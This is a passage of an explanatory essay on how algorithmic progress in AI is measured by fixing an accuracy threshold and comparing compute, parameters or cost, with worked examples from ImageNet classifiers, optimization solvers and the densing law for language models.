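# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI by the resources needed to reach a fixed accuracy

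## What is counted when accuracy is held fixed

Algorithmic progress in AI is the reduction, over time, in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Better methods are one source of improvement in AI systems, along with more computing power and more data. Computing power is fairly easy to track because chips have published speeds and prices. Methods have no comparable published figures, so researchers measure their improvement with a procedure from older parts of computer science. They fix a level of performance, find the least computation known to reach it in each year, and record how fast that amount falls. Forecasters multiply the resulting rate by the growth in computing power, so any error in the rate carries over into their forecasts.

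### Why a rising score is not enough

A higher score on a benchmark, a standard test that many research groups use, may come from a better method or from a larger budget, so tracking the best score is simpler but does not isolate progress in methods. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Most research of the period reported the score without separating the effects of method and budget.

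Another difficulty is that equal gains in a score can represent different amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown compare two five-point gains in accuracy, from 89% to 94% and from 94.99% to 99.99%. The first cuts the error rate by a little less than half, from 11% to 6%, while the second cuts it about 500-fold, from 5.01% to 0.01%. Katja Grace makes a similar point about machine translation in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), where she writes that a point gained around 90% probably adds more usefulness than a point gained around 30%. Grace also points out that the same history can look fast or slow depending on what is measured. If a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, grows linearly.

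A fixed threshold, meaning a score that every compared model must reach, avoids the problem of scale. Hernandez and Brown used a threshold of 79.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. AlexNet, the neural network that started the wave of interest in the field in 2012, had reached that level. When two models both reach 79.1%, nobody has to decide how much a percentage point is worth. Restating the threshold as an error rate, or as the logarithm of an error rate, would not change which models pass it or the resources they need to do so. The models can then be compared by the ratio between two amounts of the same resource.

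Computer scientists have long compared sorting programs by the number of steps they take, since every correct program produces the same sorted list. Neural networks give approximate answers, so researchers have to choose an accuracy threshold. The method doesn't count improvements in accuracy beyond the threshold, and it can't be used until some model has reached it.

### Memory, work, waiting and spending

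"Cost" can mean several things, and they do not fall together.

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and the parameter count is the model's size. This count determines how much memory the model takes. At two bytes each, 20 billion parameters fill 40 gigabytes. The count is a poor guide to training compute, because a developer can train a small model for a long time and some designs use only part of the model on each input. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) therefore treats training compute as proportional to the number of parameters active in each step multiplied by the number of steps.

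The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number the trained model uses on a task. A developer can use more training compute to reduce inference compute, by training a smaller model for longer. Hernandez and Brown chose training compute because they cared more about which systems people could produce than about the cost of running them. They counted operations because arithmetic limited their own research more often than memory or communication between chips did.

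Run time is how long a job takes to finish. If a chip has a peak speed of 10^14 FLOP/s and a program achieves 40% of that peak (its hardware utilisation), a job of 10^18 FLOP takes 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Two such chips might finish in half the time, with the same number of operations and about the same cost.

Institutions usually care ultimately about the financial cost of reaching the fixed accuracy, which reflects more causes than the other measures. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) splits this cost into two conversions. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, the only one of the two that concerns methods, determines how much performance those operations produce.

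| Measure | Question it answers | Why it can fall without a better training algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | How much memory does the model need? | The developer trains a smaller model for longer |
| Training compute (FLOP) | How much work does it take to make the model? | The training data are better |
| Inference compute (FLOP) | How much work does each use take? | The developer spends more on training |
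| Run time | How long is the wait? | Faster chips, more chips, higher utilisation |
| Dollar cost | How much must somebody spend? | Cheaper chips, competition among cloud providers, higher utilisation |

### The scaling curve and the shift to the left

For any one method, more training compute usually gives better results. A scaling law is a fitted curve that describes how much better, often by relating compute to loss, a measure of a model's prediction error. The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of compute over wide ranges, so it forms a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

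In a newsletter post, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes a new method as shifting the line of capability against compute to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute. The shift also raises the capability that a fixed amount of compute can achieve. Pilz and colleagues call the horizontal movement the access effect, because more people can reach a given capability, and the vertical movement the performance effect. A study that holds accuracy fixed measures the horizontal movement.

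The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* credits the concept to Davidson and colleagues, who used it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to measure techniques that developers add after training. They looked for pairs in which a smaller model with the technique beats a larger model without it. If the larger model took ten times the training compute, the technique is worth at least a factor of ten. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a general definition that compares an older reference algorithm, A, with a newer one, A′. The gain at compute C is the number f(C) for which A′ with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C.

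An invented example shows the calculation. Let the old method follow L = 10·C^(−0.1) and the new one L = 8·C^(−0.1), where L is loss and C is compute in arbitrary units. Solving each for compute gives

C_old = (10/L)^10 and C_new = (8/L)^10,

so the gain is

C_old / C_new = (10/8)^10 ≈ 9.3.

The ratio of the two requirements does not depend on the loss L. At a threshold of 1.0, the old method needs 10^10 units and the new one about 1.07 × 10^9. At a threshold of 0.5, they need about 1.02 × 10^13 and 1.10 × 10^12. The ratio is 9.3 at both thresholds because the two lines are parallel, so the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere.

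The example also shows why the score alone is a poor measure of algorithmic progress. At equal compute, the new method has a loss 20% lower. The old method with ten times as much compute would have a loss about 21% lower, so a table of scores would show two nearly equal advances. The compute equivalent of a 20% cut in loss also depends on the exponent. With an exponent of −0.05 instead of −0.1, the same cut would be equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of (10/8)^20, or about 87, because on a flatter curve the same improvement takes a larger increase in compute.

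Real curves need not be parallel, so the gain from an improvement can vary with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gives a 1.75-fold gain at the scale of GPT-2 and a 4-fold gain at the scale of the much larger PaLM. Any reported gain should therefore include the scale it applies to.

### From a total factor to a yearly rate

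If the compute needed to reach an accuracy threshold falls steadily by a total factor of G over T years, it falls by a factor of G^(1/T) each year and halves every T·ln 2/ln G years. Some studies report this halving time as the doubling time of efficiency.

Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold over seven years. The annual factor is 44^(1/7), about 1.7, so the requirement shrank by about 42% a year. The halving time is 7 × ln 2 / ln 44, about 1.28 years or 15.4 months; they report 16 months.

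These formulas are less sensitive to errors in G than to errors in T. If the true fall had been 22-fold, half as large, the halving time would lengthen only to about 19 months, because G enters through its logarithm. An error in T changes the halving time by the same proportion. Short periods are the most misleading, since a twofold gain within one month becomes 4,096-fold when stated as an annual factor, and nobody should expect that pace to last the year.

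The same arithmetic can separate the contributions of hardware and methods to a fall in dollar cost. According to figures quoted by Pilz and colleagues, training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. They also quote a doubling of hardware price performance about every two years and a halving of the compute needed for this threshold every nine months. Over four years, these rates give gains of about 4-fold and 40-fold, or 160-fold together. That is reasonably close to 200-fold, given that both rates are averages over longer periods and that cloud prices and utilisation also changed. Treating the whole 200-fold fall as progress in methods would overstate that progress about fivefold.

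### Solver benchmarks and the six domains

The procedure is older than deep learning, and its best-known early use was in linear programming, the search for the best combination of quantities under linear constraints. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns aircraft to routes. A solver for such problems can prove that it has found the optimum, which then serves as the threshold. Old commercial solvers still run, so researchers can time old and new software on the same machine.

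*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) measures how much faster optimization solvers became. In late 2007, Bixby recompiled twelve versions of the solver CPLEX, released from 1991 onwards, and ran each on 1,892 real-world problems with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He then compared each version with its successor. For every problem that at least one of the two had solved, he took the ratio of their solution times, counting a failure as 30,000 seconds, and he then took the geometric mean of the ratios. Multiplying these means gave a speed-up of over 29,000 times. Later releases of a second solver, Gurobi, which started out about as fast as the last CPLEX version tested, added a factor of 16.2. The combined speed-up is about 470,000 times over 21 years, equivalent to a doubling every 13 months, the rate that Hernandez and Brown give.

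Bixby's figure may overstate progress. Hernandez and Brown note that he led Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains, and that they knew of no related field with faster measured progress. His way of averaging raises a harder problem. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that another researcher, Lodi, compared the first and last of the CPLEX versions directly, with the same time limit, and found a speed-up factor of only 67.9. Over the 16 years between those versions, Bixby's chained factor implies a halving time of 13 months, while Lodi's direct factor implies about 32 months.

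The time limit probably explains much of the gap between the direct estimate of 67.9 and the chained estimate of 29,000. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within 30,000 seconds, and the direct comparison counts a problem that would have taken it a year as if it had taken eight hours, so 67.9 is too low. The limit affects the chained estimate less, but that estimate combines speed-ups measured on different sets of problems, and nobody has observed a 29,000-fold speed-up on any one set.

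The measured speed-up also depends on the choice of problems. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a nearly identical test set, for which he had discarded 559 "easy" problems from a library of 2,791. Koch and colleagues observe that a stricter cut-off for easy problems raises the measured speed-up and a shorter time limit lowers it. They warn that a tester who can choose both the problems and the time limit can obtain any factor. For 2001 to 2020, they found speed-ups of about 50-fold for mixed-integer solvers and 9-fold for linear ones, and they reported separately on 149 problems that no old solver could finish within 24 hours.

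Grace's study, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covered solvers and five other fields: logical satisfiability, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Not all of her estimates used a fixed performance threshold. For chess and Go, she estimated how much playing strength extra hardware adds and credited the rest of the improvement to software. MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, also defines algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware, which is the vertical shift.

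Grace acknowledged selection bias in her examples, since people write about problems on which progress has been fast. Mixed-integer programming came to attention after the fact for this reason. Solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in satisfiability competitions, where the organisers set the tests in advance, while surveys of problems chosen in hindsight showed much faster progress. She advised readers to treat many of her estimates as "optimistic rather than representative".

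Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, later tried to remove the bias by including all 113 families of exact algorithms that textbook authors had considered important enough to discuss. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved far more than hardware. For problems with a million inputs, the median family improved by 15% a year. Within a single family, the gains came in rare, large jumps, whereas Bixby's curve is smooth partly because it averages over so many problems. An annual rate taken from one task and one threshold may therefore be an average over a few jumps and the long gaps between them.

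## Retraining old and new image classifiers to the same accuracy

The best-known rate of algorithmic progress in AI is an average calculated by Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI at the time. They compared sixteen neural networks from 2012 to 2019 by the training compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at naming the object in an ImageNet photograph. The lowest requirement fell 44-fold in five steps, the first in 2014 and the second not until 2017.

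### How they counted

A paper on a new classifier usually gives the accuracy at the end of training, but only the full learning curve shows when the model passed a lower accuracy. Hernandez and Brown therefore retrained most of the models from scratch, using open-source versions written in PyTorch, a common software library. They mostly kept the settings supplied with these versions and did little tuning.

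Training runs through the photographs many times, and one pass through all 1.28 million of them is an epoch. For each model they noted how many epochs it took to equal AlexNet's accuracy, and then computed

training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs.

AlexNet spends 0.77 billion operations on an image and trained for 90 epochs, which makes about 69 billion operations for every photograph in the collection. EfficientNet-b0, the best model of 2019, spends 0.39 billion and needs 4 epochs, or about 1.6 billion. The ratio is 44. (These counts cover only the forward pass, in which the network produces its guess. Computing the corrections costs about twice as much again in every model, so it cancels out.)

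Hernandez and Brown got the figures for EfficientNet-b0 from its designers, one of whom ran an extra experiment for them, rather than training the model themselves. Without that model, the series ends in 2018 with a 25-fold gain. The 79.1% threshold is the accuracy of the PyTorch version of AlexNet, whereas the original AlexNet paper reports 83.0%. Some of that gap may come from scoring, because Hernandez and Brown tested each model on only the central crop of each photograph and could not tell whether AlexNet's designers had done the same.

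### Fewer epochs or cheaper epochs

A model can reach the accuracy threshold with less compute by training for fewer epochs or by using less compute per epoch. The total gain is the product of these two factors. Hernandez and Brown published this split for the models that set a record. The rows for VGG-11, ResNet-50 and SqueezeNet, which did not set records, are calculated from their raw counts.

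| Model | Year | Epochs needed | Billion FLOP per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 7.5 | 0.10 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 11 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| SqueezeNet | 2016 | 53 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
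| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet does more than twice as much work per image as AlexNet (hence the factor of 0.38), but it learns so much faster that training it takes 4.3 times less compute. ShuffleNet v2 does less work per image than AlexNet and also needs fewer epochs. EfficientNet-b0 does almost three times as much work per image as ShuffleNet v2, though still less than AlexNet, and needs a fifth of ShuffleNet v2's epochs.

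The model that uses the least compute per image therefore doesn't use the least compute to train. In a more extreme case, SqueezeNet uses less than a fifth of GoogLeNet's operations per image, but it takes 53 epochs to reach the threshold and needs 19% more compute to train. Counting epochs alone would be just as misleading. VGG-11 needs only 12 epochs but still takes more compute to train than AlexNet, because it uses ten times as many operations per image.

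The 44-fold gain is for the most efficient model alone. The median of the fifteen later models used 3.6 times less compute than AlexNet, and two saved none. ResNet-50 took nearly twice the compute of the older GoogLeNet and never held the efficiency record, but ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both later used its residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal around a layer. ResNet-50 was also larger than AlexNet's accuracy required, and its efficiency improved 2.1-fold when Hernandez and Brown shrank it to a more suitable size.

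They credit the overall gain to residual connections, better sizing, sparser connections between layers, batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network during training) and automated search for good designs. These attributions are partly guesswork. For batch normalisation, they cite a 14-fold saving that its inventors measured at a higher accuracy. They tried to train a ShuffleNet without it but failed, so they could not tell how much it contributed there. They also warn that gains from separate improvements may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

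### Other tasks and inference

For tasks other than image recognition, Hernandez and Brown mostly worked from published training totals. They estimated when the newer system overtook the older one during training and counted only the compute it had used up to that point.

| Task | Older and newer system | Fall in training compute | Period | Halving time they give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet at ResNet-50's accuracy (92.9%) | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b1 | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
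| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a team video game) | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

The first translation figure shows the procedure. Seq2Seq, a translation network from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The smaller version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for its full training run. It passed Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through, after 0.66 × 10^18 FLOP, so it needed about 61 times less compute to reach the same score.

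Hernandez and Brown caution that the Go and Dota results cover short periods and owe more to one research group than to a large scientific community, so the rates belong to a different regime from those in vision and translation. The original Dota system trained for ten months while the game's makers changed its balance about every two weeks, whereas the rerun started from scratch on the final version. Part of the fivefold saving therefore comes from training on a game that didn't change. The length of the period is also uncertain. OpenAI's announcement of the study puts the rerun three months after the original, not two, which would lengthen the halving time from 25 days to about 39.

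Inference efficiency improved at a similar pace. A ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations per image after five years, a halving time of 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times fewer after three and a half years, a halving time of 13 months. The ShuffleNets in the training comparison use only 5.5 times fewer operations per image, so the 18-fold figure presumably refers to a smaller version. Hernandez and Brown took the similar pace as a hint that training and inference efficiency might improve together, but noted that they had far fewer data points for inference.

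### How much the 44 depends on the set-up

AlexNet's training run is the largest source of doubt, because every gain is calculated relative to its compute. Hernandez and Brown report in a footnote that AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 epochs. The remaining 28 epochs, nearly a third of its compute, added 0.3 percentage points. If its designers had stopped at 62, the overall gain would have been 30-fold. AlexNet was improving slowly when it reached the threshold, while most later models were still improving quickly, so a slightly lower target removes much of AlexNet's compute but hardly any of EfficientNet's. The translation figures have the same bias, because they compare the older system's complete run with part of the newer one's.

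At the other end of the series, the epoch count is a coarse measure. EfficientNet-b0 needed 4 epochs, and a fifth would have reduced the gain to about 36-fold. Its designers had also shortened the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, from five epochs to one. The usual warm-up would have lasted longer than the measured run.

The learning-rate schedule mattered more. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the parameters. AlexNet's schedule cut it tenfold after every 30 epochs, and accuracy jumps at each cut. When Hernandez and Brown first trained the newer models with stepped schedules, many of them reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. They then smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet, and the measured efficiency often rose two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. The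 same architecture looks almost four times as efficient if it passes the threshold at epoch 8 instead of epoch 31. A smooth schedule is itself an algorithmic improvement, but part of the measured gain therefore comes from choices Hernandez and Brown made in 2020, not from the designs whose dates appear on the graph.

Other choices lower the estimate. Developers generally tune a model for its accuracy at the end of training, so the later models got little tuning for the early part, and more could only have increased their gains. Hernandez and Brown also believed that their version of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original, which makes the old model look stronger than it was. Finally, they left out savings from lower-precision arithmetic because they counted operations the same way regardless of precision.

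The annual rate is much sturdier than the total. With 30-fold instead of 44-fold the halving time lengthens only from 15 months to 17.

### Whether the threshold sets the rate

A more basic objection, from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, is that the rate depends on the accuracy chosen. An old method can reach an easy threshold with moderately more compute, so the new method looks only moderately better. At a hard threshold, the old method may need an enormous amount of compute or may never reach it, and nearly all of the improvement then counts as algorithmic. They illustrate this with estimated halving times of 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy (which credits only a model's first guess), 6.7 months at 80%, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months at 88%. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the estimated pace might vary by around a factor of ten.

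That factor of ten doesn't come from retrained models. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated it from an equation that they had fitted to about a hundred published results (their own headline estimate from it is nine months). In simplified form the equation is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D),

where C grows with training compute and with the year of the method, D grows with the number of training images and also with the year, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If methods improved only in their use of compute, this equation would give a halving time of about eight months at every threshold. The differences between thresholds therefore come entirely from the data term, which puts a ceiling on accuracy. With the fitted values, the ceiling for a 2012 method trained on ImageNet alone is about 86%. No amount of compute takes that method to 88%, and just below the ceiling a slight yearly improvement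 in the use of data saves a huge amount of compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of that yearly improvement is small, and its confidence interval includes zero. They also caution that their equation may not hold far from the data it was fitted to, and 88% is slightly above the accuracy the best models had reached without extra training images. Between 60% and 84% accuracy, their halving times differ by a factor of 1.4. The objection is right in principle, but the tenfold range appears only near the highest accuracy anyone had achieved.

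Hernandez and Brown had the same worry and expected the rate to depend heavily on the threshold. They were surprised to find halving times of 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and 17 months at ResNet-50's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series end with an EfficientNet and so are not independent. They also report a tenfold fall over four years for ResNet-50, which implies a halving time of 14 months, not 17. Still, 14 and 16 months are close, and Erdil and Besiroglu's equation also predicts little difference between these accuracy levels.

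Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, offers a separate check. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, fixed a score on 57 Atari games and used published learning curves to find how many frames of play each new algorithm needed to reach it. The number of frames halved every 11 months when the threshold was the score of DQN, the 2015 system that started this line of work. It halved every 10, 15 and 18 months when the thresholds were the scores of three later and mostly stronger systems. These halving times differ by less than a factor of two, and the harder thresholds tend to give slower rates, the opposite of what one would expect from Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. Fewer frames may not mean less compute, because an algorithm can save frames by using a larger network or by training on each frame several times.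 On simulated control tasks, the halving times ranged more widely, from 4 to 24 months depending on the task and the score.

Dorner found the tuning problem again. Two results from 2019 that needed exceptionally few frames used essentially a 2017 algorithm with different settings. Researchers had started to care about learning from little data, and the record improved with few new ideas.

Retrained language models give the clearest support for Erdil and Besiroglu's direction of effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network researchers commonly used for text before 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss threshold and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Spread over the same number of years, the gain at the harder threshold would give a halving time about 40% shorter. The two scaling curves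 have different slopes, so the gap between them widens as the models improve. The curves for AlexNet and EfficientNet may also differ in slope, but a comparison at one or two accuracies cannot show this.

### The gain that comes before the first success

Hernandez and Brown think their figure understates progress, mainly because the series starts from AlexNet, whose gain is 1 by definition. AlexNet reached an accuracy that no earlier system had, and matching it in 2012 by scaling up those earlier systems would have taken far more compute. That reduction in compute was also algorithmic progress, perhaps the largest single piece of it, but the figure leaves it out because nobody trained the scaled-up systems.

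They offer a thought experiment in which DQN, a system that learned to play simple video games, is scaled up until it plays Go as well as AlphaGo, the program DeepMind built for Go. This could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. Compared with trying every possibility, the gain is astronomical. They infer that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards, and they put the contribution of new capabilities at possibly 100-fold or more.

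The argument is persuasive about the direction of the error but gives little indication of its size, because the 1,000 and the 100 are guesses. Hernandez and Brown suggest replacing the guess with an estimate, made by fitting a scaling law to the older method and extending it to the new level of accuracy. But the extension has to go far beyond anything that anyone has trained, and an older method may stop improving before it reaches that accuracy. They concede that such comparisons sometimes give a ratio too large to mean much, and in those cases they would show the whole curve instead.

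Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. This directly affects how soon a smaller laboratory can afford to match last year's result. Their 16-month halving time does not give the rate of frontier progress, which is the improvement in the best capability that any model has reached. To estimate frontier progress, they multiplied their 25-fold gain up to 2018 by the growth in compute and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in what the largest experiments could do. They called that part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

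### One collection of photographs

Retraining holds fixed several things that vary in most other comparisons. Every model learned from the same photographs, so better data cannot explain the gain. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so the gain cannot come from cheaper chips or fuller use of them either, both of which helped lower dollar costs in DAWNBench, a contest on the same photographs. They also used the same software and scoring for all the models they trained themselves.

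The 44-fold reduction in compute covers only the final training run, not the automated search that tried many designs to find EfficientNet. It also leaves out some savings, since some improvements make a network train reliably under a wide range of settings and spare researchers many failed attempts.

The choice of tasks is a larger limitation. Image recognition, translation, Go and Dota had all attracted heavy investment, and everyone agreed that they had seen great progress. Hernandez and Brown expected similar rates of improvement on other tasks of that kind. They were less sure about problems such as certain kinds of reasoning, where the techniques behind the 44-fold gain might reduce the compute needed only slightly.

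More measurements could have settled some of this. In 2020, OpenAI announced that it would publicly track efficiency records for ImageNet and translation, and invited other researchers to submit theirs. As of January 2025, the page for these records, OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), had not changed since June 2020, less than two months after its creation, according to an index of public code. Interest has since moved to language models, which researchers have seldom retrained to measure algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares estimates of pre-training progress, all of which use records of models that developers had already built.

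## Counting parameters

The paper that introduced a model usually gives its parameter count, whereas finding out how much compute an old model needs requires retraining it, which takes time and hardware. The parameter count is also exact, and it doesn't depend on the learning-rate schedule or on when the developer stopped training. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers therefore often claimed to match the accuracy of a known image classifier with several times fewer parameters.

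A claim that one model has 50 times fewer parameters than another compares their storage. If both models store each parameter at the same precision, the smaller one's file is 50 times smaller. Parameter counts don't measure how many operations a model performs with each parameter or how much training it needed.

### SqueezeNet and EfficientNet

Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016), in *SqueezeNet*, matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with about 50 times fewer parameters, 1.25 million instead of 60 million. They wanted a small model for practical reasons. Sending AlexNet to a car as a software update means transferring 240 megabytes, compared with 4.8 for SqueezeNet. Some programmable chips had less than 10 megabytes of on-chip memory, enough for SqueezeNet but not for AlexNet. Servers that train a small model together also exchange less data.

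Most of the reduction in parameters came from leaving out the fully connected layers, which contain nearly all of AlexNet's parameters. Iandola and colleagues also changed the filters, the small grids of numbers that an image network slides across a picture. They made most filters 1×1, with a ninth of the parameters of a 3×3 filter, and reduced the number of inputs to the rest. To protect accuracy, they made the network shrink the image later. This adds no parameters, but the network has to apply each filter at more positions.

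A layer's share of a network's parameters can differ widely from its share of the operations, as SqueezeNet's published layer sizes show. The first layer holds 1.1% of the parameters but accounts for about 21% of the operations, because the network applies those parameters at 111 × 111 positions. The last layer holds 41% of the parameters but accounts for only about 10% of the operations, because it works on a 13 × 13 grid.

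*ChannelNets* (2018) reports that the original SqueezeNet needs 833 million operations per image and AlexNet 720 million. SqueezeNet thus needs 16% more operations than AlexNet despite having 48 times fewer parameters, and *ChannelNets* also describes it as slower. SqueezeNet's developers explain in *Keynote* (2017) that model size was at first their only metric. *Efficient Deep Learning Architectures for Fast Identification of Bacterial Strains* (2021) notes that a revised version, SqueezeNet 1.1, needs 2.4 times less computation with only 12,000 fewer parameters. Hernandez and Brown trained this version, which reduced training compute 3.6-fold.

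*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reports both parameter and operation counts for a family of classifiers. In the table below, each newer model is at least as accurate as the older one.

| Newer model | Older model | Times fewer parameters | Times fewer operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | AlexNet | 48 | 0.86 (an increase) |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | AlexNet | 49 | 2.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 | 4.9 | 11 |
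| EfficientNet-B1 | ResNet-152 | 7.6 | 16 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | ResNeXt-101 | 7.0 | 18 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | AmoebaNet-C | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | GPipe | 8.4 | not given |

The parameter factor greatly overstates the reduction in operations for SqueezeNet and understates it for most of the EfficientNets. The best-known EfficientNet claim, that the network is 8.4 times smaller than GPipe, concerns the only pair without an operation count. Neither column measures running time. EfficientNet-B1 uses 16 times fewer operations than ResNet-152 but ran only 5.7 times faster on a single processor core.

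Parameters and operations grow at different rates even within one family of networks. Tan and Le enlarge their network in steps, each of which multiplies its depth by about 1.2, its width by 1.1 and the resolution of the input image by 1.15. Parameters grow with depth and the square of width, so each step multiplies them by about 1.2 × 1.1² ≈ 1.45. Operations also grow with the square of resolution, so each step multiplies them by about 1.45 × 1.15² ≈ 1.92. From B0 to B7, the parameter count rises 12-fold and the number of operations rises 95-fold.

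### Why published size reductions don't form a series

Another way to get a small model is pruning, which means training a large model and then deleting the parameters that matter least. This often removes many parameters with little or no loss of accuracy. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) collected 81 papers on pruning but could not use them to plot model size at fixed accuracy against time. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common appeared in only 22 of them.

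Papers defined their measures inconsistently. Some defined "compression ratio" as the original size divided by the new one, others as the fraction removed. A "pruned" figure of 80% could mean that 20% of the parameters remained, a 5-fold reduction, or that 80% did, a 1.25-fold reduction. Operation counts also varied, with three papers giving 371, 724 and 1,500 million for the unpruned AlexNet. The last two may differ only because a multiplication followed by an addition can be counted as one operation or two.

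Blalock and colleagues pruned over 800 networks under controlled conditions. On ResNet-18, methods that ranked parameters across the whole network gave higher accuracy at a fixed size, while methods that pruned each layer separately gave higher accuracy at a fixed number of operations. Which method was better therefore depended on the measure. *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning* (2016) gives an earlier example, comparing two pruned versions of AlexNet with similar accuracy. One was only 15% smaller but needed 3.2 times fewer operations and an estimated 1.7 times less energy.

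### The densing law

Language models brought parameter counting back in a more careful form. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compare every model with a common reference family instead of with whichever rival its developers chose. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂(S) / N,

where N is the model's actual parameter count, S is its benchmark score and N̂(S) is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to reach that score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model would, its density is 3.

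To find N̂, they trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. They fitted the loss on benchmark answers as

L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β),

where D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). An S-shaped curve, fitted with the help of larger models, then converts loss into a score. Running both curves backwards turns any score into a parameter count, provided that D has a fixed value. Xiao and colleagues set it at one trillion tokens.

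They applied this to 29 open models released since Llama-1 in February 2023, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. A line through the successive records,

ln ρ_max = A·t + B,

has a slope A of about 0.0073 per day, so the highest density doubles every ln 2/A ≈ 95 days. (They also give the figure as 3.3 months.) The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. That is about 11-fold a year, against the 1.7-fold a year that Hernandez and Brown found for training compute in image recognition.

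Some of the uncertainty comes from the small size of the reference models, the largest of which has 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 50 billion tokens. Estimating Gemma-2-9B's effective size as 27 billion parameters at a trillion tokens requires extrapolating the loss curve more than 30-fold in size and 20-fold in data. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models, and that some developers' training data may contain test questions or similar material, which would inflate recent scores. Their team also developed the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest.

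### Parameters exchanged for training data

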